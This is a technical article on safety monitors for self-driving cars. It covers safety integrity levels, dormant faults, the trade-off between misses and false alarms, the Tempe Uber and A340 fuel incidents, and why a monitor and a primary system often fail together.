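Other industries have long set numerical requirements for equipment that acts only in an emergency, such as a valve that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure rises too far. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses the probability of failure on demand, which for a car's monitor is the miss probability. It defines four safety integrity levels:

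| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The worked budget falls on the boundary between levels 2 and 3, so a monitor with any margin would have to reach level 3. To meet Mobileye's figure, the monitor would have to exceed level 4.

These bands apply to equipment that faces no more than one demand a year. At one demand per 100,000 miles, a private car that covers 10,000 miles a year faces one every ten years. A busy robotaxi could cover more than 100,000 miles a year and so exceed the limit. For more frequent demands, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

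A monitor can meet the calculated target for level 3 and still miss more than 1 demand in 1,000, because the calculation covers only random hardware failures. Chips and relays fail at rates that manufacturers can measure. A design fault in software is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the situation that triggers it occurs. IEC 61508 requires stricter development and testing methods at higher levels, on the view that careful work leaves fewer such faults, but it does not convert those methods into a measured failure probability.

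ISO 26262, the car industry's version, makes a similar division. It grades each hazard from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could control it. For grade D, the most demanding, the usual target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour that would violate the safety goal. For software, the standard specifies how engineers should design, review and test the code, but sets no target failure rate.

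A monitor can work exactly as its engineers intended and still overlook a trailer. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this case, which the hardware target and the coding rules do not. It requires the manufacturer to look for conditions that could trigger such behaviour, to set criteria for an acceptable remaining risk, and to show that the car meets them. The standard describes ways to derive a target but does not set one. The EU regulation makes the same distinction between "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, and "operational safety", which concerns hazards that arise without any fault, and it gives missed detection as an example of such a hazard.

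The manufacturer therefore has to use a budget like the one above to work out how often a fault-free monitor may miss, and then find evidence that the monitor meets that requirement.

### Faults that lie dormant

Hardware faults still use up part of the allowed miss rate, and they are unusually easy to overlook in a monitor. If a fault disables the primary system's steering, somebody will notice within seconds. But a monitor that has lost its connection to the brakes behaves just like a working one on an ordinary day, since neither intervenes. The fault stays hidden until a test reveals it or the monitor has to brake.

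The chance that a demand finds the monitor broken is its average unavailability, the fraction of driving time during which it could not act. For a monitor that engineers test at regular intervals and repair at once, this is approximately:

average unavailability = fault rate × test interval / 2

We divide by two because a fault can appear at any moment between tests, so on average it has been present for half the interval when the next test finds it. The approximation holds when faults are much rarer than tests.

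At a rate of one undetected fault per million hours, a self-test every 10 hours, about once a day for a robotaxi, gives an unavailability of 0.000001 × 10 / 2 = 0.000005. That is one 200th of the budget of 0.001 in the worked example. A test every 2,000 hours would use up the whole budget. A test every 3,000 hours gives 0.0015, which exceeds the budget even if the monitor never misjudges a scene.

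Relying on real demands to expose the faults, without any tests, would be worse. At 30 mph, the car in the worked budget drives about 3,300 hours between demands. Each dormant fault would last until the next demand and cause a miss. At one fault per million hours, the car would have a serious crash at least once every 30 million miles, more than three times as often as the target allows.

The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. A test that only checks whether the monitor's computer responds will not find a jammed brake valve. Suppose a test every 10 hours finds 90% of faults, and the other 10% are found only at a workshop inspection every 3,000 hours. The unavailability is then 0.9 × 0.000005 + 0.1 × 0.0015, or about 0.00015. That is thirty times the figure for a perfect test, and nearly all of it comes from faults that the 10-hourly test cannot detect, so testing every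 hour instead would hardly help. A better test would exercise the whole chain, such as by feeding the monitor an artificial obstacle while the car is parked and checking that the brakes engage.

ISO 26262's measure for such hardware faults, the latent-fault metric, has a target of at least 90% for grade D. The EU regulation requires an automated driving system to "self-diagnose faults and failures", but doesn't specify how often. It also requires that inspectors at periodic roadworthiness tests be able to check the system's failure warning light and, where the vehicle's technology allows, the integrity of its software. Those inspections may be a year or more apart, so they can't replace a daily self-test.

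Self-tests cannot reduce the misses of a monitor that works as designed. The miss probability is approximately the monitor's unavailability plus the probability that a healthy monitor misses. Frequent, thorough tests can make the unavailability negligible, which leaves almost all of the allowed miss probability for misses by a healthy monitor.

### A model of four designs

The arrangement of monitors and backups also affects how much harm a fault does. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for a highway pilot, a Level 4 system for motorways. It models each design as a set of components that fail at random, and calculates the probability that the car has reached a safe state (a controlled stop) or an unsafe one after a given number of hours.

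In the layered design, the primary driving system and the backup each have their own monitor. In the single-monitor design, one monitor checks both. In AD-EYE, a monitor sets operating limits for the primary system and hands control to a backup if the primary exceeds them, but nothing checks the backup. The voting design has no separate monitor. Three complete driving systems run side by side, and a simple voter follows the majority.

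The researchers assumed that every complex component, including the monitors, had a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure per 100,000 hours. For simple components such as voters, they assumed 10⁻⁶ per hour. In the baseline case, 87.5% of complex-component failures were independent and the rest came from shared causes. A complex component that failed had a 30% chance of becoming erratic, producing wrong outputs, and otherwise went silent. If no component could decide what to do, the car made a stop it had planned in advance, which succeeded 85% of the time.

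In the model, a monitor misses a dangerous plan only if it has failed erratically. An erratic monitor may approve a dangerous plan or reject a safe one, and the car enters the unsafe state if it follows a dangerous plan that the monitor approved. The model therefore leaves out the case where a working monitor overlooks a trailer.

The safest design depended on the time horizon:

| Design | Safety up to 35,000 hours | Chance of eventually ending in a safe state |
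|---|---|---|
| Layered | Highest | Similar to voting with rare disagreement |
| Single-monitor | Second overall, and steadier over time | Second highest |
| AD-EYE | Below the single-monitor design | Highest |
| Voting | Near the single-monitor design if healthy systems rarely disagree, lowest of all if they often do | Lower if they rarely disagree, higher if they often do |

The layered design did better over the shorter horizon, but its performance declined faster because it can keep driving after losing its backup, and a second failure may then be dangerous. The single-monitor design begins an emergency response after any single failure, which reduces its driving time but limits how long it operates with something broken. The last column covers the period until each car stops for good, without repairs.

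AD-EYE's results include an example of a dormant fault. The average time before an AD-EYE car stopped rose as erratic failures became more common, which would look like an improvement if time in service were the only measure. Drago and colleagues explain that an erratic failure in the car's unchecked backup can go unnoticed, so the car keeps driving with a backup that might steer it into danger.

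The assumed inputs limit what the results can show about real cars. Drago and colleagues used the same failure rates for all four designs because they had no reliable data to justify different ones. They took their parameter values from preliminary estimates and guidelines agreed with an industry working group, and did not check the model against real vehicles. They also left out repairs and delays in detecting faults, although a robotaxi that drives 10 hours a day would take almost ten years to reach 35,000 hours and would visit a workshop many times in that period.

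Some of these inputs matter more than the misses. In the single-monitor design, a monitor that goes silent forces the pre-planned stop. With the baseline figures, this happens about 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and 15% of the stops fail. Silent monitors alone would therefore put the car in an unsafe state roughly once per million hours. Raising the success rate of the stop to 95%, the highest value the researchers tried, would cut that by two-thirds. They found that the single-monitor design and AD-EYE were the most sensitive to the stop's success rate.

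The assumed demand rate is also very low. If the primary system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and 30% of failures cause erratic behaviour, it starts giving dangerous commands about once in 330,000 hours. At 60 mph, that is once in 20 million miles, or 200 times less often than in the worked budget.

The paper states that the ranking stays stable when all failure rates change together, but it does not list those rates among the parameters it varied. Multiplying them all by ten would be almost the same as speeding up time tenfold, so the eventual outcomes would barely change, but AD-EYE would overtake the layered design about ten times sooner, perhaps within the working life of a car.

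## Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

A monitor that always kept the brakes on would never miss a dangerous scene, but the car could not move. A usable monitor's miss rate depends on how well it tells dangerous scenes from harmless ones and on how many false alarms the car's maker will accept.

### One score, two kinds of error

Suppose a monitor gives each scene a single danger score and brakes when the score exceeds a threshold. In ordinary driving, the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores taken during a demand, at the last moment when braking could still prevent the crash, follow a second bell curve with the same standard deviation and an average of 4. The curves overlap because some harmless objects, such as a drifting plastic bag, get high scores, while some real hazards, such as a dark trailer that reflects little laser light, get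 low ones.

| Threshold | Demands missed | False alarms per decision in ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 3 | 16% | 1 in 740 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1 in 44 |
| 0.91 | 0.1% | 1 in 5.5 |

The threshold in the bottom row meets the example budget of one miss in 1,000 demands, but at ten decisions a second it produces nearly two false alarms every second. Engineers can use recorded data to choose a threshold that keeps misses below a set limit, but the overlap between the curves determines the false-alarm rate at that threshold. To reduce both errors at once, they have to give the monitor better information, which moves the curves apart.

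### Why rare demands make it worse

The car in the worked budget meets one demand per 100,000 miles, which takes about 12 million seconds at 30 mph. A monitor that decides ten times a second therefore makes about 120 million decisions for each demand.

A false-alarm rate of one in a million per decision sounds excellent, but it gives:

false alarms per demand = 120,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 120

The car would brake for no reason about once every 830 miles. Even if the monitor never missed a demand, fewer than 1% of its interventions would be necessary. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem: when an event is rare enough, most alarms from even a very accurate test are false. A better primary system makes the problem worse by making demands rarer. At one demand per million miles, there would be 1,200 false alarms for each demand.

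False alarms come in clusters, which helps a little. An overhanging branch may trigger several in a row, but the passengers feel only one jolt. If each needless braking spans five decisions, the 120 false alarms amount to 24 braking episodes.

The two bell curves would have to be about 8.7 standard deviations apart, instead of 4, for the monitor to miss only 1 demand in 1,000 and raise only one false alarm per demand. That figure is optimistic because real scores rarely follow bell curves exactly, and the extreme values, which matter most here, are the hardest to measure.

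### What a false alarm costs

Littlewood and Rushby write the risk of a monitored system as a sum. Leaving out faults in parts that the monitor shares with the system it watches, it is roughly:

risk = (cost of a miss × rate of misses) + (cost of a false alarm × rate of false alarms)

The rarity of demands keeps the first term small but does not reduce the second. At 24 episodes of needless braking per 100,000 miles, the car brakes needlessly 24,000 times in 100 million miles. If one of those episodes caused a serious crash, false alarms alone would use up the target of one serious crash per 100 million miles.

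The same reasoning can justify a monitor that misses most demands, if designers cannot build one that discriminates better. Suppose that a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as an average false alarm, so braking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash exceeds about 1 in 10,000. Before the score is taken into account, the chance that a given decision is the critical one in a demand is 1 in 120 million. The score therefore has to be about 12,000 times as likely in a demand as in ordinary driving for braking to be worthwhile. With the original bell curves, that puts the threshold at about 4.35, where the monitor misses 64% of demands.

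There is little evidence on how often needless braking causes crashes. In its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the NTSB counted 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Needless braking may have contributed to some of these, but the report does not give the causes, and drivers also rear-end cars that brake for good reason.

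A false alarm can also stop a vehicle where nobody expects it to stop. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner lorries after 18 complaints that they had braked with no obstacle on the road. Some came to a complete stop in the travel lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. The investigation was still open in November 2026.

Costs like these put developers under pressure to mute the monitor, either by delaying its alarms or by ignoring them under certain conditions.

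### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
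|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected the woman; the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, assumed to be stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | 45 | Reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 | Found an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Recognised a bicycle fully in the car's path and an imminent collision; suppressed braking |
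| 0.2 | 41 | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the woman had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. These flaws delayed it by more than four seconds.

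The software then held back the brakes for one of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber called this "action suppression" and used it in any emergency, which it defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a deceleration that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed (jerk). During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber told the investigators that it feared false alarms, which would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

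If the hazard was still there after the one-second suppression, the car would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. Safety depended on the operator, but the car did not alert her when the suppression began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

Removing the suppression alone would have reduced the impact speed only slightly, because the car's jerk limit also ruled out the sudden braking that an emergency requires. The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software recognised the emergency. If it had started braking at once within that limit, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Both calculations ignore any delay in the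 brakes themselves.

The suppression was part of the primary system. The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was closer to a separate monitor, but Uber switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize competing commands, not because of false alarms.

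Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it overstates the system's performance, but Thatcham, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a test track with the same model of car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

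Uber gradually removed the suppression and resolved the conflicts with Volvo's braking. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

### A warning that counted only if both computers had failed

In February 2005, about 11 hours into a flight from Hong Kong to London, one engine of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel and stopped. A second began to lose power a few minutes later. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines. The system that pumped fuel between the tanks had stopped working eight hours earlier, but the fuel warning never sounded.

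Figures in the AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*, by Britain's air accident investigators, suggest that the muted warning would have given the crew more than 20 minutes to pump fuel across by hand. The first engine's tank fell to 1,000 kg at 02:58 and was losing about 33 kg a minute. The backup sensor signals low fuel at between 704 and 840 kg, which the tank would have reached by about 03:07, at least 22 minutes before the engine ran down at 03:29.

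The investigators do not say why Airbus made the warning computer ignore this signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby only infer that the aim was to avoid false alarms, since the main computers used more sensor data and could measure the fuel level more accurately. The AAIB recommended that the backup signal should trigger a warning whatever the state of the other computers.

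False alarms had already done a different kind of harm on this aircraft. The fuel computers reported spurious faults so often that crews had a routine for clearing them and then paid them little attention. When one computer reported a fault after take-off that could not be cleared, the crew were not particularly concerned. Two software updates had failed to stop the spurious messages, and the airline was about to install a third.

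### Measured trade-offs

Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) give the clearest published example of the trade-off in *Safe Perception*, a successor to the lidar-grid monitor that checks the primary system's object list. They first tested an ordinary learned lidar detector, without a monitor, on recorded drives with 3,046 objects on the road, up to 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side. The detector reports an object when its confidence exceeds a threshold.

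| Confidence threshold | Objects missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 115 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 |

The detector was also very sensitive to the threshold. In one scene, raising the threshold by 0.1 made the detector miss a truck directly ahead. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.3, it still missed a cyclist in plain view.

The monitor starts with a simple rule. It estimates the height of the road surface and scores each lidar point by how far it is above the road, ignoring anything high enough to drive under. Keeping every point with at least a medium score missed 4 objects and produced 539 false detections. Keeping only points with a high score reduced the false detections to 41 but increased the misses to 15.

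They then added two neural networks to classify the ambiguous points, one using lidar and the other using camera images. The networks could add points to the high-scoring group but could not remove any, so a network's mistake could never hide an obvious obstacle. This version missed 4 objects, the same number as the most sensitive setting, but made 59 false detections, about a ninth as many. It could reduce false detections without missing more objects because the networks supplied new information. However, the networks are harder to verify than a height rule, so adding them makes the monitor less simple.

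Buerkle and colleagues report a miss rate below 0.2% and a false-alarm rate below 2%. The false-alarm rate is the share of the monitor's detections that were false, 59 out of 3,101. Because it is not a rate per decision, it cannot show how often a car would brake needlessly. The miss rate, like any recall figure, is a share of objects rather than of occasions when the monitor needed to act. All four missed objects were largely hidden behind other cars that the monitor did detect, so none of them would have been a miss that mattered for safety.

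A newer comparison, in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, uses three measures that capture both errors. Each is a share of all the images in the test:

- safety gain: images with an error that the monitor flags
- residual hazard: images with an error that the monitor does not flag
- availability cost: images without an error that the monitor flags anyway

Safety gain and residual hazard together make up all the errors, so safety gain divided by their sum is the share of errors that the monitor catches. The researchers ran a camera-based detector on dashboard images and counted an error as hazardous if the detector missed a car in a marked region ahead. The monitors used the weather, road type, time of day and image quality to judge whether the detector was likely to be wrong, and did not look for the missing car themselves.

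| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Hazardous errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.43 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.39 | 38% |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.40 | 23% |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.77 | 85% |
| Fuzzy rules (the paper's own) | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.03 | 0% |

A monitor that flags images at random will flag about the same share of hazards as of harmless images. None of the other monitors did much better. The neural network had the highest safety gain mainly because it flagged more than three-quarters of all images. The paper argues that its own monitor protects the car without reducing availability as much as the others do, and it attributes the low safety gain to a shortage of hazards left to catch. But the neural network caught most of those hazards, while the fuzzy rules caught none.

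The percentages in the last column are rough. The test contained only about a dozen hazardous images, and the safety gain and residual hazard do not add up to the same total for every monitor, as they should. Still, the neural network would have looked like a good monitor if judged by its safety gain without its availability cost.

### Emergency braking in production cars

Millions of ordinary cars already have a kind of monitor, automatic emergency braking, which brakes if the driver does not. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* quotes the head of NHTSA as saying that it is standard on almost all new light vehicles in the United States.

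In 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule, FMVSS 127, that makes automatic emergency braking compulsory and tests it for both misses and false alarms, though most of the tests are for misses. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that a car must avoid contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a crash is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives a year.

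Two scenarios test for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, which road crews lay across holes. In the other, it drives between two vehicles that stand outside its path, according to *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by 4activeSystems, a maker of test equipment. These are sensible choices, since a large metal object on or beside the road can resemble an obstacle on radar. But a system could pass both tests and still brake unnecessarily for something else. Land Line reports that lorry drivers have told regulators about false braking for the shadow of an overpass and for guardrails on a curve. A few runs over a steel plate also could not distinguish a false-alarm rate of one in a million decisions from one in 120 million.

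Carmakers are struggling to pass the tests for misses. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give large manufacturers until September 2031 to comply with its automatic emergency braking rule, two years longer than planned. Its preliminary tests of 2025 models found that current systems have trouble at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The industry's trade association objected in 2024 that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", presumably in part by making cars brake when their drivers did not want them to.

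It is much less clear how often production cars brake without cause. Calculating that rate requires the number of needless interventions and the total miles driven. Complaints don't include the mileage, and they undercount the interventions because many drivers who feel an unexplained jolt never report it.

### Ways to ease the trade-off

Designers can make false alarms less harmful by starting with a gentler response. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a false fuel alarm on the A340 would only have sent the pilots to their troubleshooting procedures, so a fairly unreliable monitor would have been acceptable. In a car, a moderately high monitor score could trigger mild braking, with full braking reserved for very high scores.

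The gentle stage uses up distance, however. A car at 50 km/h needs 13.8 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared, once the brakes engage. If it first brakes for one second at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 23 metres. Waiting a second and then braking hard takes nearly 28 metres, so gentle braking is better than waiting, but it has to begin early enough to leave room for the hard braking. The gradual slowdown in Tempe began 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to help.

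A monitor can also reduce false alarms by ignoring objects that don't matter. Buerkle and colleagues counted only objects on the road within 36 metres, which excludes distant cars and most roadside trees. Any zone of fixed size is too short to stop in above a certain speed, which for 36 metres is about 74 km/h on a dry road with a brake delay of 0.3 seconds. The method also needs an accurate map, since errors in the mapped road edge caused some of the false detections in their test and could also place a pedestrian outside the zone. Uber's software also filtered objects by relevance. It treated an unknown object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path, which is one reason it reacted so late to the woman crossing the road.

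Independent sensors can reduce both errors, depending on how the monitor combines them. Suppose that each sensor misses 1% of demands and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 decisions, and that the sensors' errors are independent:

| When the monitor brakes | Demands missed | False alarms per decision |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor detects a hazard (no others fitted) | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Either of two sensors detects it | 0.01% | 1 in 5,000 |
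| Both of two sensors detect it | 2% | 1 in 100 million |
| At least two of three sensors detect it | 0.03% | 1 in 33 million |

Requiring two sensors to agree before raising an alarm nearly eliminates false alarms but doubles the misses. Requiring agreement from any two of three sensors produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than a single sensor, but the improvement is smaller if the same fog or darkness affects all three.

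The monitor can also wait for several detections in a row before braking. If random sensor noise causes a false detection in 1 decision out of 100, requiring three in a row cuts the rate to one in a million, but a lasting cause such as a low branch will still be there at the third decision. Real obstacles can also fail this test. If the monitor detects an obstacle in 90% of decisions, independently each time, its first three decisions will all detect the obstacle only 73% of the time. Even when they do, waiting for the two extra decisions delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 metres.

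Whether a delay is safe depends on how fast the danger develops. The A340's main fuel computers waited for 60 seconds of low readings before giving a warning, during which the engine would burn about 33 of its last 1,000 kg of fuel. In Tempe, one second of confirmation took up most of the remaining time.

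## Why the monitor may fail when the driving system fails

If two sensors each miss 1% of demands and their errors are independent, both will miss the same demand 0.01% of the time. A popular argument for trusting a car with a monitor uses the same multiplication. Engineers test the driving system and the monitor, then multiply their failure rates to get a crash rate far lower than either test could establish alone.

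### The multiplication argument

With the figures from the worked budget, the argument runs as follows:

1. Driving alone, the primary system would have a serious crash once every 100,000 miles.
2. In tests on road hazards of all kinds, the monitor misses 1 in 1,000.
3. The monitor does no worse on the hazards that the primary system mishandles than on hazards in general.
4. The car will therefore have one serious crash per 100 million miles.

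Engineers who want to rely on the result after a software update to the primary system must also assume that the update does not change the monitor's miss probability.

The multiplication is valid if the miss probability refers to demands. But demands are rare and ordinary hazards are common, so the argument instead uses a figure that engineers can measure on ordinary hazards. Terrosi and colleagues call this solution "illusory". They explain that it is attractive because measuring the two factors separately takes far less testing than measuring the crash rate, and because the reasoning seems to remain valid through frequent changes to the driving software.

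*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from Mobileye, proposes a target of one death per billion hours of driving. According to the paper, testing a whole car against that target would take more than a billion hours, about as much driving as 3.3 million American cars do in a year. It proposes three sensing subsystems instead, each built separately and on a different technology. The car treats a situation as dangerous only if at least two of the three classify it as dangerous.

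Their argument doesn't need full independence. It assumes only that for any two subsystems

P(both miss a danger) ≤ c × P(one misses it) × P(the other misses it)

where c is a constant, equal to 1 if the misses are independent. Suppose that each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p. Three different pairs could outvote the remaining subsystem, so the chance that the car misses the danger is at most 3cp². Counting false alarms in the same way doubles the total to 6cp². If c is 1, a total of one in a billion allows each subsystem one mistake of each kind in about 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 100,000 examples per subsystem would be enough, in place of a billion.

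Weast gives a simpler version with two channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely alone. Human drivers have about 2 injury accidents per 100,000 hours. If each channel failed that often, both would fail together 4 times in 10 billion hours, 50,000 times less often than human drivers have injury accidents. Weast says a fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate an adequate failure rate for a single channel within a few months.

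The choice of an hour is arbitrary, but it affects the answer. If Weast had used the chance of failure per minute, the same two channels would have come out 60 times safer. Two failures at random times do no harm unless they overlap, and the calculation leaves out how long a failure lasts. In traffic, however, the channels fail on particular objects rather than at random times, and both encounter the same object at the same moment.

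Both papers are about sensing channels, but their reasoning also applies to a primary system and its monitor, because a crash happens only if both systems fail.

### Hard situations are hard for both

The mathematics of joint failure comes from research on software for critical systems, where engineers hoped that several separately written versions of a program would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who each write their own version. For every possible input x, let θ(x) be the share of versions that fail on it. The chance that two versions picked at random both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that the program will meet, this gives:

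P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so the versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers worked separately. When one version fails, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

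A monitor works differently from the system it watches, so the two need separate measures of difficulty. Let a(x) be the chance that the primary system fails in situation x, and b(x) the chance that the monitor does. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions built by different methods. In that case:

P(both fail) = P(primary system fails) × P(monitor fails) + covariance of a and b

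The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller showed that using different methods for the two systems reduces joint failures, and that in theory the systems could fail together even less often than if their failures were independent.

Suppose the driving system and the monitor each fail 10% of the time in the same 1% of situations, and never fail in the other 99%. Each system then fails in 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all situations, or once in 1,000. If their failures are independent within the hard 1%, they fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of all situations, or once in 10,000. Multiplying the two overall failure rates would give once in a million, which is 100 times too low.

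In a test on hazards of all kinds, this monitor would miss 1 in 1,000 and seem to meet the budget in the worked example. But the primary system fails only in hard situations, and in those the monitor misses 1 in 10. If the car needs the monitor once per 100,000 miles, it would have a serious crash every million miles instead of every 100 million.

The result depends on how far the two sets of hard situations overlap:

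| Share of hard situations in common | Both systems fail | Demands that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Half | 1 in 20,000 | 5% |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| None | Never | 0% |

In this example, multiplication gives the right answer only if the overlap is 1%. If the overlap is 10%, the car is ten times as dangerous as calculated.

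Complete overlap corresponds to c = 100 in the Mobileye formula. Each subsystem would then have to be ten times as reliable, making each kind of mistake only once in about 775,000 hours. Testing the subsystems separately cannot measure c, because c describes how they fail together. If engineers assumed that c was 1 when it was really 100, a given pair of subsystems would miss the same danger once in 60 million hours instead of the expected once in 6 billion, and 100,000 hours of data would almost certainly not contain one such case.

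### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. In 1984 the researchers ran all the versions on the same million test cases and compared their answers with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

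Of the 27 versions, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the versions had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 126 tests. Instead, more than one failed on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once.

Some pairs of versions were far from independent, while others were nearly as independent as the multiplication argument assumes, so no single correction factor would have worked for every pair. One Virginia version failed 71 times, and two of the California versions failed on every one of those 71 tests. One of those two California versions failed only 427 times in the million tests, so chance alone would probably have produced no shared failures. The least reliable version, with 9,656 failures, shared 15 of them with a version that failed 1,149 times, when chance would have given about 11.

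About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and these shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may simply be harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts had been the hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. They did not think the specification had caused the shared mistakes.

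They warn that the result may not extend to other applications. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and students wrote them. However, the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

A second version still reduced failures by a factor of more than 60, though the factor would have been about 1,900 if the versions had failed independently. The paper's table of shared failures covers all 162 pairs with one version from each university. On average, such a pair failed together 11 times in a million tests, while a single version failed about 700 times.

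Littlewood and Rushby say that if two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, it would be wrong to claim that the pair fails only once in a million, but the benefit of using both can still be considerable. They mention that Airbus aircraft have flown for many years with diverse flight-control software and apparently no critical failure in the functions it protects.

### Why a checker is no exception

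*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) finds that the probability of a system and its checker failing together includes a covariance term, as it does for multiple versions of the same software. Their failures therefore can't be assumed to be independent, even though a monitor might be expected to make different mistakes from the driving system because it only checks a plan and doesn't have to produce one. The paper notes that software engineers have long doubted claims of independence for multiple versions while accepting checkers as obviously good practice.

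They conclude that engineers cannot define a monitor's coverage without specifying the system, or the range of systems, that it checks. The same monitor could in principle have any coverage from 0 to 1, depending on which failures the primary system produces. As the recalls described earlier suggest, a monitor that looks only for obstacles could have excellent coverage for a car that overlooks stationary lorries and none for a car that drives past school buses with their stop arms out.

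Popov and Strigini also warn against calculating a monitor's overall coverage by weighting each condition by its share of driving. The correct weight is the condition's share of demands, which depends on the primary system. Suppose that a monitor misses 0.1% of hazards by day and 10% at night, and that 90% of driving takes place by day. Weighting by driving gives a miss probability of about 1.1%. But if the primary system also performs worse in the dark, so that 90% of demands arise at night, the true figure is 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 10%, or about 9%.

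### Shared causes

Difficult situations make it more likely that the driving system and the monitor will both fail, but in most of them at least one still works. A shared cause of failure is more serious because it makes both fail together.

The monitor and the driving system can fail together if they share sensors. For example, if both use the same front camera, mud on the lens can block the view of both. Weast argues that when a car merges camera, radar and lidar data into a single picture of the road, the picture may be wrong if any one sensor fails, even though the sensors overlap.

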